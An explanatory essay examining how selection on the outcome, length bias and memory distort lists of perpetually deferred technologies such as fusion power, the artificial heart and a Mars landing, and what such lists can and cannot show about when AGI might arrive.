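# Selection effects in lists of perpetually deferred technologies, and what such lists imply about AGI

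## What are lists of perpetually deferred technologies, and what are they said to show about AGI?

A list of perpetually deferred technologies contains technical goals that someone expected to be achieved by a certain date and that people are still working towards after that date has passed. The usual entries are electricity from nuclear fusion, a useful quantum computer, a permanent artificial heart and a crewed landing on Mars. People cite these lists in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The heads of major AI laboratories have said they expect AGI within a few years, and a sceptic can answer that people said much the same about fusion. The strength of that answer depends mostly on how the entries got onto the list.

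### What people promised

The oldest of the famous predicted dates is for fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that fusion would yield useful electric power by 1975, as Time reported in *The Atomic Future* (1955). Some scientists thought him highly optimistic, and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 forecast in which David Rose expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, which meant 2003 at the latest.

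In 1964 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a programme that aimed to test a total artificial heart in a human by 14 February 1970, according to Caplan and Zink's *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices*. Its master plan also called for mass-production specifications by 1970, a timetable that the National Library of Medicine's *Directing the Artificial Heart Program at NIH, 1972-1974* describes as "wildly optimistic". The NIH's own director, James Shannon, wrote in 1966 that he did not think total replacement feasible at the time, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program*. Fuchs and Kadio's *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (2026) reports that the only total artificial heart with US approval is approved as a bridge to a transplant, and that no company sells an approved device that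 is fully implantable.

A crewed Mars landing has had more target dates than either. NASA officials named 1984 at a press conference in May 1969, according to Inside Science's *What Apollo Tells Us About the Next Moon Missions* (2019). Later that year a panel under Vice President Spiro Agnew settled on 1986, provided Congress paid for it, according to Time's *Why Humanity Keeps Putting Off the Trip to Mars*. In 1990 President George Bush promised a landing before 20 July 2019, which the Taipei Times (2020) calls the most audacious pledge up to then. In July 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, estimated that a landing was five to seven years away, as Jin reported in *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе* (2026). NASA now gives no official date, according to Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026).

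Quantum computing is the youngest of the four. The promised machine would be large and reliable enough to do work that ordinary computers cannot, such as breaking today's encryption with the factoring method Peter Shor published in 1994.

### "Thirty years away, and always will be"

Fusion also gave the lists their catchphrase, and nobody seems to know who coined it. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026) found nothing earlier than one researcher's recollection from the 1960s, when the figure was fifty years, and a 1986 conference panel, when it was 25 or 30. The familiar wording was in print by 1990. Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* quotes it from Business Week, where the physicist Robert Park attributed it to "people" in general and added that the wait now looked more like 60 years. Popik thinks it was modelled on an older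 joke about Brazil, the country of the future.

The number of years in the joke has changed over time. Looking back on six decades of briefings in *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalled that the predicted wait had matched the age of the research programmes when they were ten, twenty and thirty years old. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022, with waits from 8 years to 86. They fitted a curve to these and concluded that the expected wait rose from about 19 years in the early 1990s to 28 a decade later, then fell to about 18, and that the joke is therefore wrong. Their data only weakly support that conclusion. A straight line through the same figures shows no statistically significant trend, and at least ten of the 45 statements are the joke itself, entered as a forecast. One of these, recorded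 as a prediction of 50 years, comes from a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away.

The saying has spread to Mars landings and AGI. A Space.com essay, *When is the Mars Generation*, says that a human landing on Mars has "always" been about 20 years away since the early 1970s. In June 2026, Chambers predicted in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away* that AGI would be like nuclear fusion, "perpetually 5 to 10 years away".

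### The argument in steps

Chambers is in company. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) tells the fusion joke and then applies it to AGI. Bill Bennett's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* (2021) put AGI beside nuclear fusion and the true driverless car as things that were not going to happen soon. (The company Waymo now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several US cities, so anyone reusing that list has to decide whether the car still belongs on it.)

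These are passing remarks, and none of the writers sets the reasoning out in full. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Fusion power, the artificial heart, the Mars landing and similar goals missed the dates that their advocates gave, often several times over.
2. Ambitious technical goals of this sort usually slip.
3. AGI is a goal of this sort.
4. So AGI will probably miss the dates that people now give for it.
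5. When they give new dates it will miss those too. AGI will keep slipping.

Step 1 is broadly true, but not in every case. Bhabha, for example, kept to his date when reporters asked him again at the next Geneva conference. "Twenty minus two," he said, according to Modern Power Systems. Step 2, which is unstated, is the first weak step. "Usually" is a claim about frequency, and four well-remembered cases are not enough to establish one. Step 5 needs even more evidence, since a goal can miss five predicted dates and be met by the sixth.

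In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) describes a similar argument that today's AI projections are probably too optimistic because the field has repeatedly over-promised. This version depends only on AI's own record, not on a list of other technologies.

### Some vocabulary

Forecasters have names for the parts of this reasoning. Suppose a family wants to know how long a new kitchen will take. They can add up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiles, which is the *inside view*, or ask how long other people's kitchens took, which is the *outside view*. The other kitchens are the *reference class*, meaning past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast it from their outcomes. If 30 kitchens out of 40 ran late, the *base rate* of lateness is 75%.

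It matters where the 40 came from. If the family went through every building permit the town issued in one year, the permits are their *sampling frame*, the stated source from which they draw every qualifying case. Stories from dinner parties are a worse source, because people rarely talk about a kitchen that was finished on time. The family also needs rules for *coding*, which means turning each messy history into data. For example, the family has to decide whether a kitchen is finished when the stove works or when the last tile is on the wall.

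Whether Bhabha's prediction counts as fulfilled can depend on which version is coded. Time reported that he promised electric power, but Gateway House quotes him as promising a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades". In December 2022 the US National Ignition Facility announced a controlled fusion reaction that gave out more energy than went into the fuel. A coder using Bhabha's own wording could therefore record fusion as having arrived 47 years late, while one using Time's wording would record it as still pending.

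A base rate compiled without a sampling frame depends on what its author remembers. Yarrow Bouchard, a blogger who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, argues, partly from history, that AGI needs new fundamental science and that a science has never, "as far as I know", gone from its unsettled beginnings to mastered engineering in only seven years. The qualifier shows that the claim rests on memory, and Bouchard names no set of sciences and no rule for when to start or stop counting. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than seven years later. Whether this refutes the claim depends on the starting date, because someone could instead count from the discovery of radioactivity in the 1890s.

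Estimates based on memory can just as easily be optimistic. According to Modern Power Systems, during the excitement of the first Geneva conferences, another leading figure in nuclear power believed that new technologies normally took about twenty years to reach practical use, and that the fast breeder reactor would too.

### Which goals is the list a sample of?

Step 2 is about ambitious technical goals in general, but the examples in step 1 come from a much narrower set. The argument treats three different populations as one, and it helps to separate them.

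The widest set consists of every goal that anyone ever set a date for. Time's 1955 report from Geneva contains several besides Bhabha's. The Americans expected their reactor at Shippingport to start delivering power to Pittsburgh in 1957, and it did. The British planned to get 40% of their electricity from reactors by 1975 and fell far short. Neither goal appears on lists of deferred technologies, because the Americans met theirs and nobody is still waiting for the British one.

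The population of open goals excludes those that people have already met or given up. Its success rate is therefore zero, however many goals in the wider population were met. It also contains a disproportionate share of slow goals, because the quick ones have already left it.

The goals famous for being late are an even narrower group. A goal gets into this group by missing its dates conspicuously enough for people to joke about it, so the fact that every member has slipped follows from how the group was selected.

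The share of technologies that slipped is informative only in the widest population, because only there could it have turned out either high or low. That share is the rate required for step 2. People who make these lists choose their examples from technologies famous for being late, then generalize as though they had looked at the whole population.

### What follows about AGI

A reader persuaded by the list could conclude that AGI will miss the next promised date, that it will not exist by some given year, or that it will never exist. These conclusions are very different. If a company promises AGI for 2028 and it arrives in 2029, the first conclusion is correct, but anyone who was counting on AGI being decades away is still wrong.

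Sceptics differ over whether AGI will arrive late or never. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* commits to a year in its title. Bouchard (2025) also commits to a year in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. That post argues mainly from how slowly AI systems learn and hardly at all from history, and it grants that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe". Chambers's "perpetually", taken literally, means never. World of Weird Things reports that decades of bad estimates are why so many sceptics doubt that fusion will happen at all.

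The artificial heart shows why the difference matters. In 1988 Claude Lenfant, who directed the US heart institute, tried to cancel the programme and argued that a totally implantable heart was at least ten years away. He was right that it would not arrive by 1998. But in July 2001, as Caplan and Zink recount, surgeons replaced Robert Tools's heart with the first such device, in a clinical trial. A forecast of "never" would already have looked wrong to anyone who counts a trial as arrival.

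Each belief also needs its own evidence. Testing the first requires comparing promised dates with what happened. Testing the second requires data on waiting times, including those for goals that were reached quickly. Establishing the third would require examples of goals that people had shown to be impossible or had abandoned for good. A list of open goals, however long, cannot establish it, because nobody yet knows whether fusion power or a Mars landing will be achieved.

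### Cherry-picking, and a fair reply

Critics of such lists can object that the compiler knew the outcomes and picked the late technologies. A compiler who preferred successes could start with the Moon landing, which President Kennedy promised in 1961 for the end of the decade and which took place in July 1969. The planners of the artificial heart also reasoned from a favourable example. According to the Institute of Medicine, their advisers judged in 1964 that the remaining problems were largely engineering ones, and so could be tackled with the approach the space programme was then using. That comparison misled the planners about the heart, and a hand-picked set of failures could similarly mislead people about AGI.

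One fair reply is that AGI really is an old unmet goal, so nobody had to search for its resemblance to fusion. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. He also found that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A forecaster who ignored these failed predictions would be ignoring evidence.

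The reply justifies comparing AGI with other old, overdue goals, but not only with those that are still overdue. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. By 1987 that goal was twenty years late and would have fit on a list of deferred technologies alongside fusion and travel to Mars. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and computer chess no longer counted as a deferred technology.

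## Why does a list of unfinished goals overstate delay?

In 1987, a sceptic could have listed fusion power, the artificial heart, a crewed Mars landing and a computer that beats the world chess champion as goals nobody had met. A sceptic updating the list in 1998, after Deep Blue's win, would have dropped chess and again counted no successes. The count stays at zero however many goals people meet, because the sceptic removes each one once it is met. Social scientists call this *selection on the outcome*, because the sceptic chooses goals that are unmet and then uses them to estimate how often goals are met.

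Making the list more thorough does not solve the problem, because even a list of every open technical goal in the world would contain no finished ones. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) gives a historical parallel in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Suppose that stronger neighbours conquered every sixteenth-century state that failed to adopt some military innovation. A historian who studied every eighteenth-century state would find the innovation everywhere and could not tell whether it had mattered, because the states without it no longer existed.

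### What the zero would be worth in an honest sample

A run of cases in which an event never happened can be informative if nobody chose the cases for that reason. Surgeons face this situation when a new operation has not yet gone badly wrong. If the risk per operation is *p*, the chance that *n* independent operations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that leaves a 5% chance of this outcome solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that risk is close to 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

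For technical goals, the equivalent of the risk per operation is the *hazard*, the probability that a goal still open at the start of a year is met during that year. Suppose someone in 1976 had picked eight goals at random from all the technical goals announced by then, and all eight were still open in 2026. That would be 50 years for each goal, or 400 goal-years, without one being met. By the rule of three, the hazard would be at most 3/400, or 0.75% a year. This would be good evidence for the sceptic, since a goal with that hazard has about a 14% chance of being met in the next 20 years and an even chance of still being open after 90.

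Even with this honest draw, the rule would have limits because it assumes independent observations, and 50 years of waiting for the same goal are not independent in the way that 50 different patients are. Counting goals instead of years is safer. If none of the eight goals drawn arrived within 50 years, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 31% for the share of all goals in the hat that arrive in that time.

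The cap is also not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% upper bound as if it were a cautious estimate can make later decisions worse, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers when no event has occurred. For the eight goals, starting with every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 50-year chance of 10%. Starting with the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives a chance below 6%.

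The cap on the hazard, the yearly chance that an open goal is met, is valid only if the goals were picked without regard to whether they would be met. Suppose that the true hazard is 5% and that 104 goals were open in 1976. About eight of them would still be open 50 years later. A compiler who looked for unmet goals in 2026 would find those eight, count 400 goal-years with no arrivals, and cap the hazard at 0.75%, when the true figure was almost seven times higher. Eight goals picked at random in 1976 would have had about a one in 800 million chance of all remaining unmet. But a compiler who looks for unmet goals will always find those eight, and could find eight at almost any hazard by searching a large enough pool, so a list made this way can't cap the hazard.

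### How slow goals pile up

Listing only unfinished goals also overrepresents slow ones. A goal that takes 80 years to reach stays unfinished 40 times as long as one that takes two years, so someone who compiles a list on a randomly chosen day is 40 times as likely to include the 80-year goal. Statisticians call this *length bias*.

A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that people set ten technical goals every year. Eight of the ten are fast and wait 10 years on average. The other two are slow and wait 80 years on average. The waits are exponential, which means that each goal's hazard stays the same however old the goal gets. Once this has gone on for long enough, the number of open goals of each kind settles at the number set per year times the average wait:

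- fast goals: 8 × 10 = 80 open at any time
- slow goals: 2 × 80 = 160 open at any time

Slow goals make up a fifth of the goals people set, but two thirds of the open ones. Their share is even larger if a compiler lists only goals that are conspicuously late, say open for more than 30 years. With exponential waits, 5% of the open fast goals (e^(−30/10)) are that old, which is four goals, and 69% of the open slow goals (e^(−30/80)) are, which is 110. Slow goals are therefore 110 of the 114 goals on the list, or about 96.5%.

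The effect on the apparent waiting time is just as strong. Half of the goals in the example arrive within about nine years. The average wait is 24 years for all goals, but 113 years, from setting to arrival, for the goals open on a given day. The general formula for the second figure is the average of the squared waits divided by the average wait, here 2,720/24. Even someone who knew when each open goal would arrive, and averaged those waits, would overstate the average wait for all goals nearly fivefold.

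The example assumes a steady supply of new goals. Statisticians make the same assumption when they define length-biased data, as *Pseudo-Observation Approach for Length-Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* explains. If the number of new goals grew by 3% a year, more of the open goals would be young, and only 43% would be slow. Slow goals would still make up 91% of those open for more than 30 years, so a list of famously late goals over-represents slow ones under either assumption.

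The same effect appears in data on people. In *Slipping into and out of Poverty*, Bane and Ellwood found that most Americans who are poor at any given moment are in the middle of a rather long spell of poverty, although many spells are very short. In a University at Albany exercise, *Dynamics of spells of poverty*, students reproduce this finding with a model of "fast movers" and "slow movers" much like the example above, then try to make it fail by varying the share of slow movers from 5% to 50%.

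A study of dementia shows how large the error can be. *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival after the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson et al., 2001) started from a random sample of 10,263 Canadians aged 65 or over. The researchers analysed 821 people who already had dementia at the time of the survey, established when their symptoms had begun, and followed them for five years. Median survival from onset was 6.6 years, but the sample missed people whose illness had progressed so quickly that they died before the survey. After adjustment for this, the median fell to 3.3 years.

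A later study, *Is Dementia More Fatal Than Previously Estimated?*, compared new cases directly with existing ones. Over two years, dementia raised the death rate about three times as much in the new cases, even though those cases were milder.

### AGI has been open for seventy years

A sceptic can fairly reply that AGI should be compared with other old goals, because people have already pursued it for 70 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. AGI can no longer be one of the goals that were achieved quickly, so a forecaster who compared it with every goal anyone ever set would underestimate the delay.

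The invented example supports the sceptic. The table tracks 1,000 goals, 800 fast and 200 slow, from the day people set them.

| Age of the goal | Still open, of 1,000 | Share of these that are slow | Chance of arriving in the next year | Chance of arriving in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 20% | 7.9% | 74% |
| 30 years | 177 | 78% | 3.1% | 37% |
| 70 years | 84 | 99% | 1.3% | 23% |

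(The 78% is for goals exactly 30 years old. The 96.5% given earlier also covers much older ones.)

A new goal has a 74% chance of being achieved within 20 years, but a goal that is still unfinished after 70 years has a 23% chance of being achieved in the next 20. The chance falls because fast goals are achieved early, so an old unfinished goal is more likely to be a slow one. The individual goals have not become harder. In this example, anyone who ignored AGI's age would overestimate its chance of arriving within 20 years by a factor of more than three.

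Of the 84 goals still unmet at the age of 70, 19 (23%) were met before they turned 90. A compiler who looks only at goals still unmet at 90 sees the other 65, so the rate appears to be zero. The sceptic is right to compare AGI with old goals, but the comparison should include all 84 that were unmet at AGI's current age, including the 19 that have since been met.

Medical statisticians have a standard way to calculate the rate of an event at each age. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes it for patient registries, and it also applies to goals. At each age, the analyst divides the number of events by the number of cases in the *risk set*, which are those under observation that could still have the event. The analyst must handle two kinds of incomplete record carefully.

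A case that is still unresolved when observation stops is *censored*, so the analyst knows only a minimum waiting time. Fusion's wait since Bhabha's prediction in 1955, for example, is at least 71 years. A censored case stays in the risk set until its last observed age. A goal that people have abandoned needs a different rule, because it may never be achieved. A case has *delayed entry*, also called left truncation, if observation begins after its clock started. It joins the risk set only at the age when observation began.

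Both rules noticeably change the estimate. In one simulation by Alligon and colleagues, the true median wait was 25. Dropping the censored cases, which left only completed waits, gave an estimate of 22.1, while treating them correctly gave 25.1. A second simulation had the same true median, but cases came under observation at random later times, so 42% were missed because their event happened before observation began. Ignoring this delayed entry gave a median of 31.3, while allowing for it gave 24.4.

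The tutorial also describes a well-known error of this type, in a study that concluded that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. But an actor has to live long enough to win, so the winners could not have died in the years before their award. A reanalysis found no significant difference.

The 1987 list also contains years of this kind. By then, 32 years had passed since the prediction or plan described earlier for fusion, 30 for chess, 23 for the artificial heart and 18 for the Mars landing. Between 1987 and 2026, fusion, the Mars landing and the heart (coded here as still open) each add 39 goal-years without an arrival, while chess adds ten and then arrives. One arrival in 127 goal-years gives a hazard of about 0.8% a year. Including the 103 goal-years from before 1987 would wrongly cut that to 0.4%, because a goal that arrived in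 those years could not have been on the 1987 list. The same calculation would apply to a proper sample, but four goals chosen from memory are too few to estimate the hazard, and chess is among them because of how it turned out.

The same reasoning applies to the 400 goal-years on the hand-picked list of eight. All 400 came before the compiler chose the goals, so none of them is evidence about the hazard. The list can provide that evidence only if someone tracks the goals from then on.

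Lists of late technologies often violate the conditions that delayed entry requires. According to *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival*, analysts can use existing cases without bias if they know when each case began and if when a case enters the study is unrelated to when its event occurs, after adjusting for the other factors in the model. Technical goals tend to become known for lateness only after several missed dates, and a compiler may leave out a goal that looks close to success. Either pattern links when a goal enters the list to how much longer it will take to achieve. Putting chess back on the list at its 1987 age is fair only if people would have listed it in 1987. A compiler therefore needs a rule for finding old goals that does not depend on their reputation.

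The figure of 23% comes from invented waiting times and has no bearing on the real chances of AGI. Changing the assumptions moves it a good deal:

- If slow goals take 40 years on average instead of 80, it rises to 40%. If they take 200 years, it falls to 10%.
- If a quarter of the slow goals are in fact impossible, it falls to 13%.
- Exponential waits imply that decades of work bring a goal no closer. If a slow goal's hazard instead grows in proportion to its age, with the average wait still 80 years, the figure is 33%.

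Under each of these assumptions, someone listing unmet goals would produce the same kind of list, with many old goals and no achieved ones. Telling the cases apart requires data on goals that were achieved late.

### Hand-picked cases in political science and economics

Geddes tested a theory of economic growth by adding the cases that earlier studies had left out. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth in developing countries usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control of workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour contributed to growth. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under state control, strikes nearly impossible, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth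 in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

Among the East Asian countries that regional specialists knew best, the repression score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample of developing countries, which included slow-growing ones, it accounted for 7%, and growth was if anything slightly lower where repression was higher. Some of the theories applied only to countries that had already partly industrialized, so Geddes also tested the countries at least as advanced as South Korea. Among these, the score accounted for 1% of the variation in the working-paper version. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as those in fast-growing ones.

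A list of deferred technologies cannot show how much any feature contributes to delay, because it leaves out the goals that were achieved. Fusion, the artificial heart and the Mars landing are all ambitious, expensive and technically hard, but so was the Apollo programme, which succeeded. To predict that AGI will be delayed because it shares these features, one would first need to check how common they are among achieved goals.

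Geddes also tested a theory of revolutions. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military pressure contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises, provided that the society had certain features, such as self-governing peasant villages. Geddes took nine Latin American countries with those features and looked for wars in which one of them lost and was either invaded or stripped of territory. Seven such defeats led to no revolution within 20 years. Two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a recent defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory.

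Geddes does not claim to have refuted either theory. The growth test leaves out other influences, and losing a war is a crude measure of what Skocpol means by foreign pressure. Geddes also grants that cases chosen by their outcome are ideal for working out in detail how something came about. A historian can choose fusion because it was delayed and still explain the delay, but the same case is a poor basis for estimating how often technologies are delayed. Critics of selection can also make mistakes. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the same problem, finds that misunderstandings about what a study's outcome variable is sometimes hold up the debate.

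Geddes's last example shows how a study's end date can affect its conclusion. The economist Albert Hirschman followed inflation in Chile up to 1961 and suggested that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing up prices and wages was futile. Inflation had just dropped from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. A list of unmet goals also ends on a particular date, and a list from 1987 would have included computer chess ten years before that goal was met.

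Another of Hirschman's ideas was tested in a similar way on a much larger scale. In a 1967 book based on 11 development projects, he argued that planners typically underestimate how hard a project will be, but underestimate their own creativity even more. He thought the first mistake was lucky, because otherwise they would never begin, and once they are committed, their creativity makes the project turn out well. He called this the Hiding Hand. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) tested it on 2,062 dams, railways, roads and other large projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually have exceeded their forecasts by more than costs did. But on average, costs were 39% above the estimate and benefits were 10% below.

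Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had figures for both costs and benefits on only 327 of the projects. About 72 of these (22%) fitted Hirschman's pattern, more than six times as many projects as Hirschman studied. The other 78% include every project whose benefits did not exceed the forecast by more than its costs did, so 78% is not a failure rate. One project that fitted the pattern is a German light-rail line that cost 78% more than planned and delivered benefits 158% above the forecast. An author could fill a book with true stories of the Hiding Hand from this database, even though most of the 327 projects did not fit the pattern.

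Lavagnon Ika disputed the result. He asked World Bank project supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate how it had gone. From 161 answers he concluded that the Hiding Hand was four times as common as the opposite pattern, in which costs overrun and benefits fall short. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objected that people remember their projects as better than they were. He added that Ika had counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success and only three as failure, so random answers would have produced mostly successes. Both objections are sound. A third is that supervisors who can choose which project to recall select the sample themselves, much as people do when they name technologies that are always late.

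In Hirschman's case the wider sample favoured the pessimists, so correcting for selection does not always support optimism. The database also has its own selection problem, which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein partly acknowledge. They think badly run projects are less likely to release their figures, so the true overruns are probably larger. A project also needs a final cost or a record of actual use to enter the database. The figures therefore measure overruns among finished projects, not how many projects were never finished.

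## Which goals are forgotten, and how should abandoned ones be counted?

A list of deferred technologies leaves out both the goals that people have met, such as computer chess, and those they have abandoned. Critics of the lists tend to say that people remember famous failures and forget quiet successes. If so, adding the missing successes would correct the bias. Historians of technology mostly complain of the opposite, that abandoned projects are missing from the record. If they are right, a critic who adds only successes will overestimate the success rate.

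### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the *availability heuristic* and tested it in ten experiments. In one, Stanford students listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Nineteen were names of very famous people, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 were of less famous people, such as William Fulbright. In each recording, the very famous people were all of one sex and the less famous people were all of the other.

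Some of the students then wrote down every name they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 students judged whether they had heard more men's names or more women's, and 80 of them chose the sex with the famous names, even though there were fewer of those.

The two groups were almost the same size, which partly explains why so many students were wrong. Famous names made up 49% of the recording and 59% of the names recalled, so anyone who estimated the share from memory would have been about ten percentage points too high. The error could be far larger for technologies, because the students had just heard every name, whereas most people have never heard of most of the goals that engineers once set.

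The experiment also doesn't show the direction of the error, because it varied fame and did not examine success. Famous examples include both fusion, known for being late, and the Moon landing, equally well known for being on time.

Another experiment in the same paper may be closer to the case of technology. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people favoured first place for most of the letters. In another version, offering money for accuracy made no difference. People can search their memory more easily for words that begin with K than for words like "ask". Similarly, the phrase "always thirty years away" can help people recall fusion and Mars, but no stock phrase helps them recall things that came late and then became ordinary. This is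 only an analogy, since nobody in these experiments had to recall a technology.

### Goals that stopped being goals

Someone compiling a list could certainly miss goals that have been met, such as speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, compared its attraction to that of schemes for turning water into petrol, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer or going to the Moon. In 1995 the research firm Gartner put speech recognition on its first chart of emerging technologies. The investor Michael Mullany recalls in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) that people then thought it was almost ready, and that it took decades longer. Today people dictate messages to their phones without thinking of this as a long-delayed goal that has been met.

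CNRS News, the magazine of the French national research organisation, lists the videophone as a flop. It did fail as a product, but hundreds of millions of people now make video calls on phones and laptops, which are rarely called videophones.

The historian Reinhold Bauer counts Growian, a giant German wind turbine, among the sensational failures of the past. Engineers designed it around 1980 to generate three megawatts, but it stood still for most of its short life. Turbines of three megawatts and more are now standard equipment, so people remember Growian's failure more readily than the later success.

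Beating humans at the board game Go was once a distant goal too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a computer a hundred years, or even longer. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The match made headlines around the world, but Go has since dropped off lists of things that computers cannot do.

These four cases show that a search under a goal's old name can suggest that it failed when it has been met. They can't show how often this happens, because they were easy to find only in hindsight.

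### Projects that left no trace

By contrast, the historian David Edgerton (2008) argues in *Invention*, a chapter of his book *The Shock of the Old*, that historians have written about the invention of "only some of the technologies which were later successful". Most inventions, in his view, are forgotten and often lost. One of his examples is the Nernst lamp, a German electric light that one could light with a match. Around 1900 it worried General Electric, which set up its research laboratory partly in response to such threats. The lamp had only modest success, and few people today know it existed.

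Edgerton's one relevant statistic is that owners have kept at most 10% of all patents in force for their full term. This is a poor measure of abandoned goals. An owner may stop paying renewal fees because a better version has replaced the patented invention, and, as Edgerton points out, a patent doesn't show how important the invention is.

Other historians also say that failure has been neglected. *Failed innovations* (Bauer, 2013) reports that Howard Mumford Jones asked for more research on failure in 1959, that other scholars repeated the request for decades, and that a few people began to act on it only in the late 1980s. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, also finds that historians have concentrated on what worked. Scholars who study failure may be inclined to think it neglected, and none of them gives a count.

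Marketing research comes closer to measuring the error that Edgerton describes, though for companies rather than technical goals. Several studies had found that the first company in a market usually keeps a large share of it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that the databases behind this finding left out companies that had not survived and relied on the memories of people in the industry. They checked sources from the time each market began and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. Survivors had been credited with being first because people had forgotten the companies that came before them.

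However, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) observes that failed innovations often receive significant attention in the popular press. This is probably true of expensive failures and funny ones. Bauer's list of spectacular German failures also includes a fast breeder reactor and the Cargolifter, a freight airship. He adds that none of them seriously damaged the reputation of innovation.

Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) argue in *The Technology Effect* that people have come to link technology with success because successes are dramatic and failures get little publicity. They asked students to sort words as quickly as possible, with technology sharing a key sometimes with success and sometimes with failure. Of 60 students, 58 were faster when technology shared a key with success. In a second version, which used products instead of industries, 49 of 53 were faster with that pairing.

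In another of their experiments, students decided how much thorium to claim from a shared mine whose output might grow. Those told that growth depended on swarm robotics, an unfamiliar technology, claimed 20.1 units on average, while those told it depended on solar power claimed 16.7, although both groups were given the same odds of growth. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Solar power also made students no more optimistic than random fluctuations in mining did, for which the average claim was 17.3 units.

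The sorting result is much stronger, but it measures how the students felt about the word "technology". Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone to recall successes and failures, so their explanation that people have forgotten the failures remains a guess. The students could have picked up the same association from advertising.

### What happened to the entries on Gartner's charts

A better test is to take a list written at the time and check what happened to each entry. Gartner has published such a list most years since 1995, as a chart that places a few dozen technologies along a curve called the *hype cycle*. The curve rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to a plateau, where the technology is in ordinary use.

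In 2016, Mullany reviewed about twenty years of these charts. From the first one, he picked out object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that is now so common he calls it background noise, and "emergent computing", which has disappeared from public consciousness. Someone who knew only that both had dropped off the chart could not tell which had succeeded and which had failed.

The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work with its own count. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went through the whole cycle, from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. If those that recovered are the ones that completed the cycle, about half of all the technologies fell into the trough, and 30% of the total stayed there.

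The fifth understates the success rate, because many technologies come into wide use without a slump. The Economist names cloud computing, solar power and social media. The six in ten may overstate the failure rate, since a technology that is in the trough when the count ends may still recover. AI is an example. The article described it as a field that had been through repeated slumps without reaching the last stage of the cycle, and reported that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services. That share has since risen a good deal.

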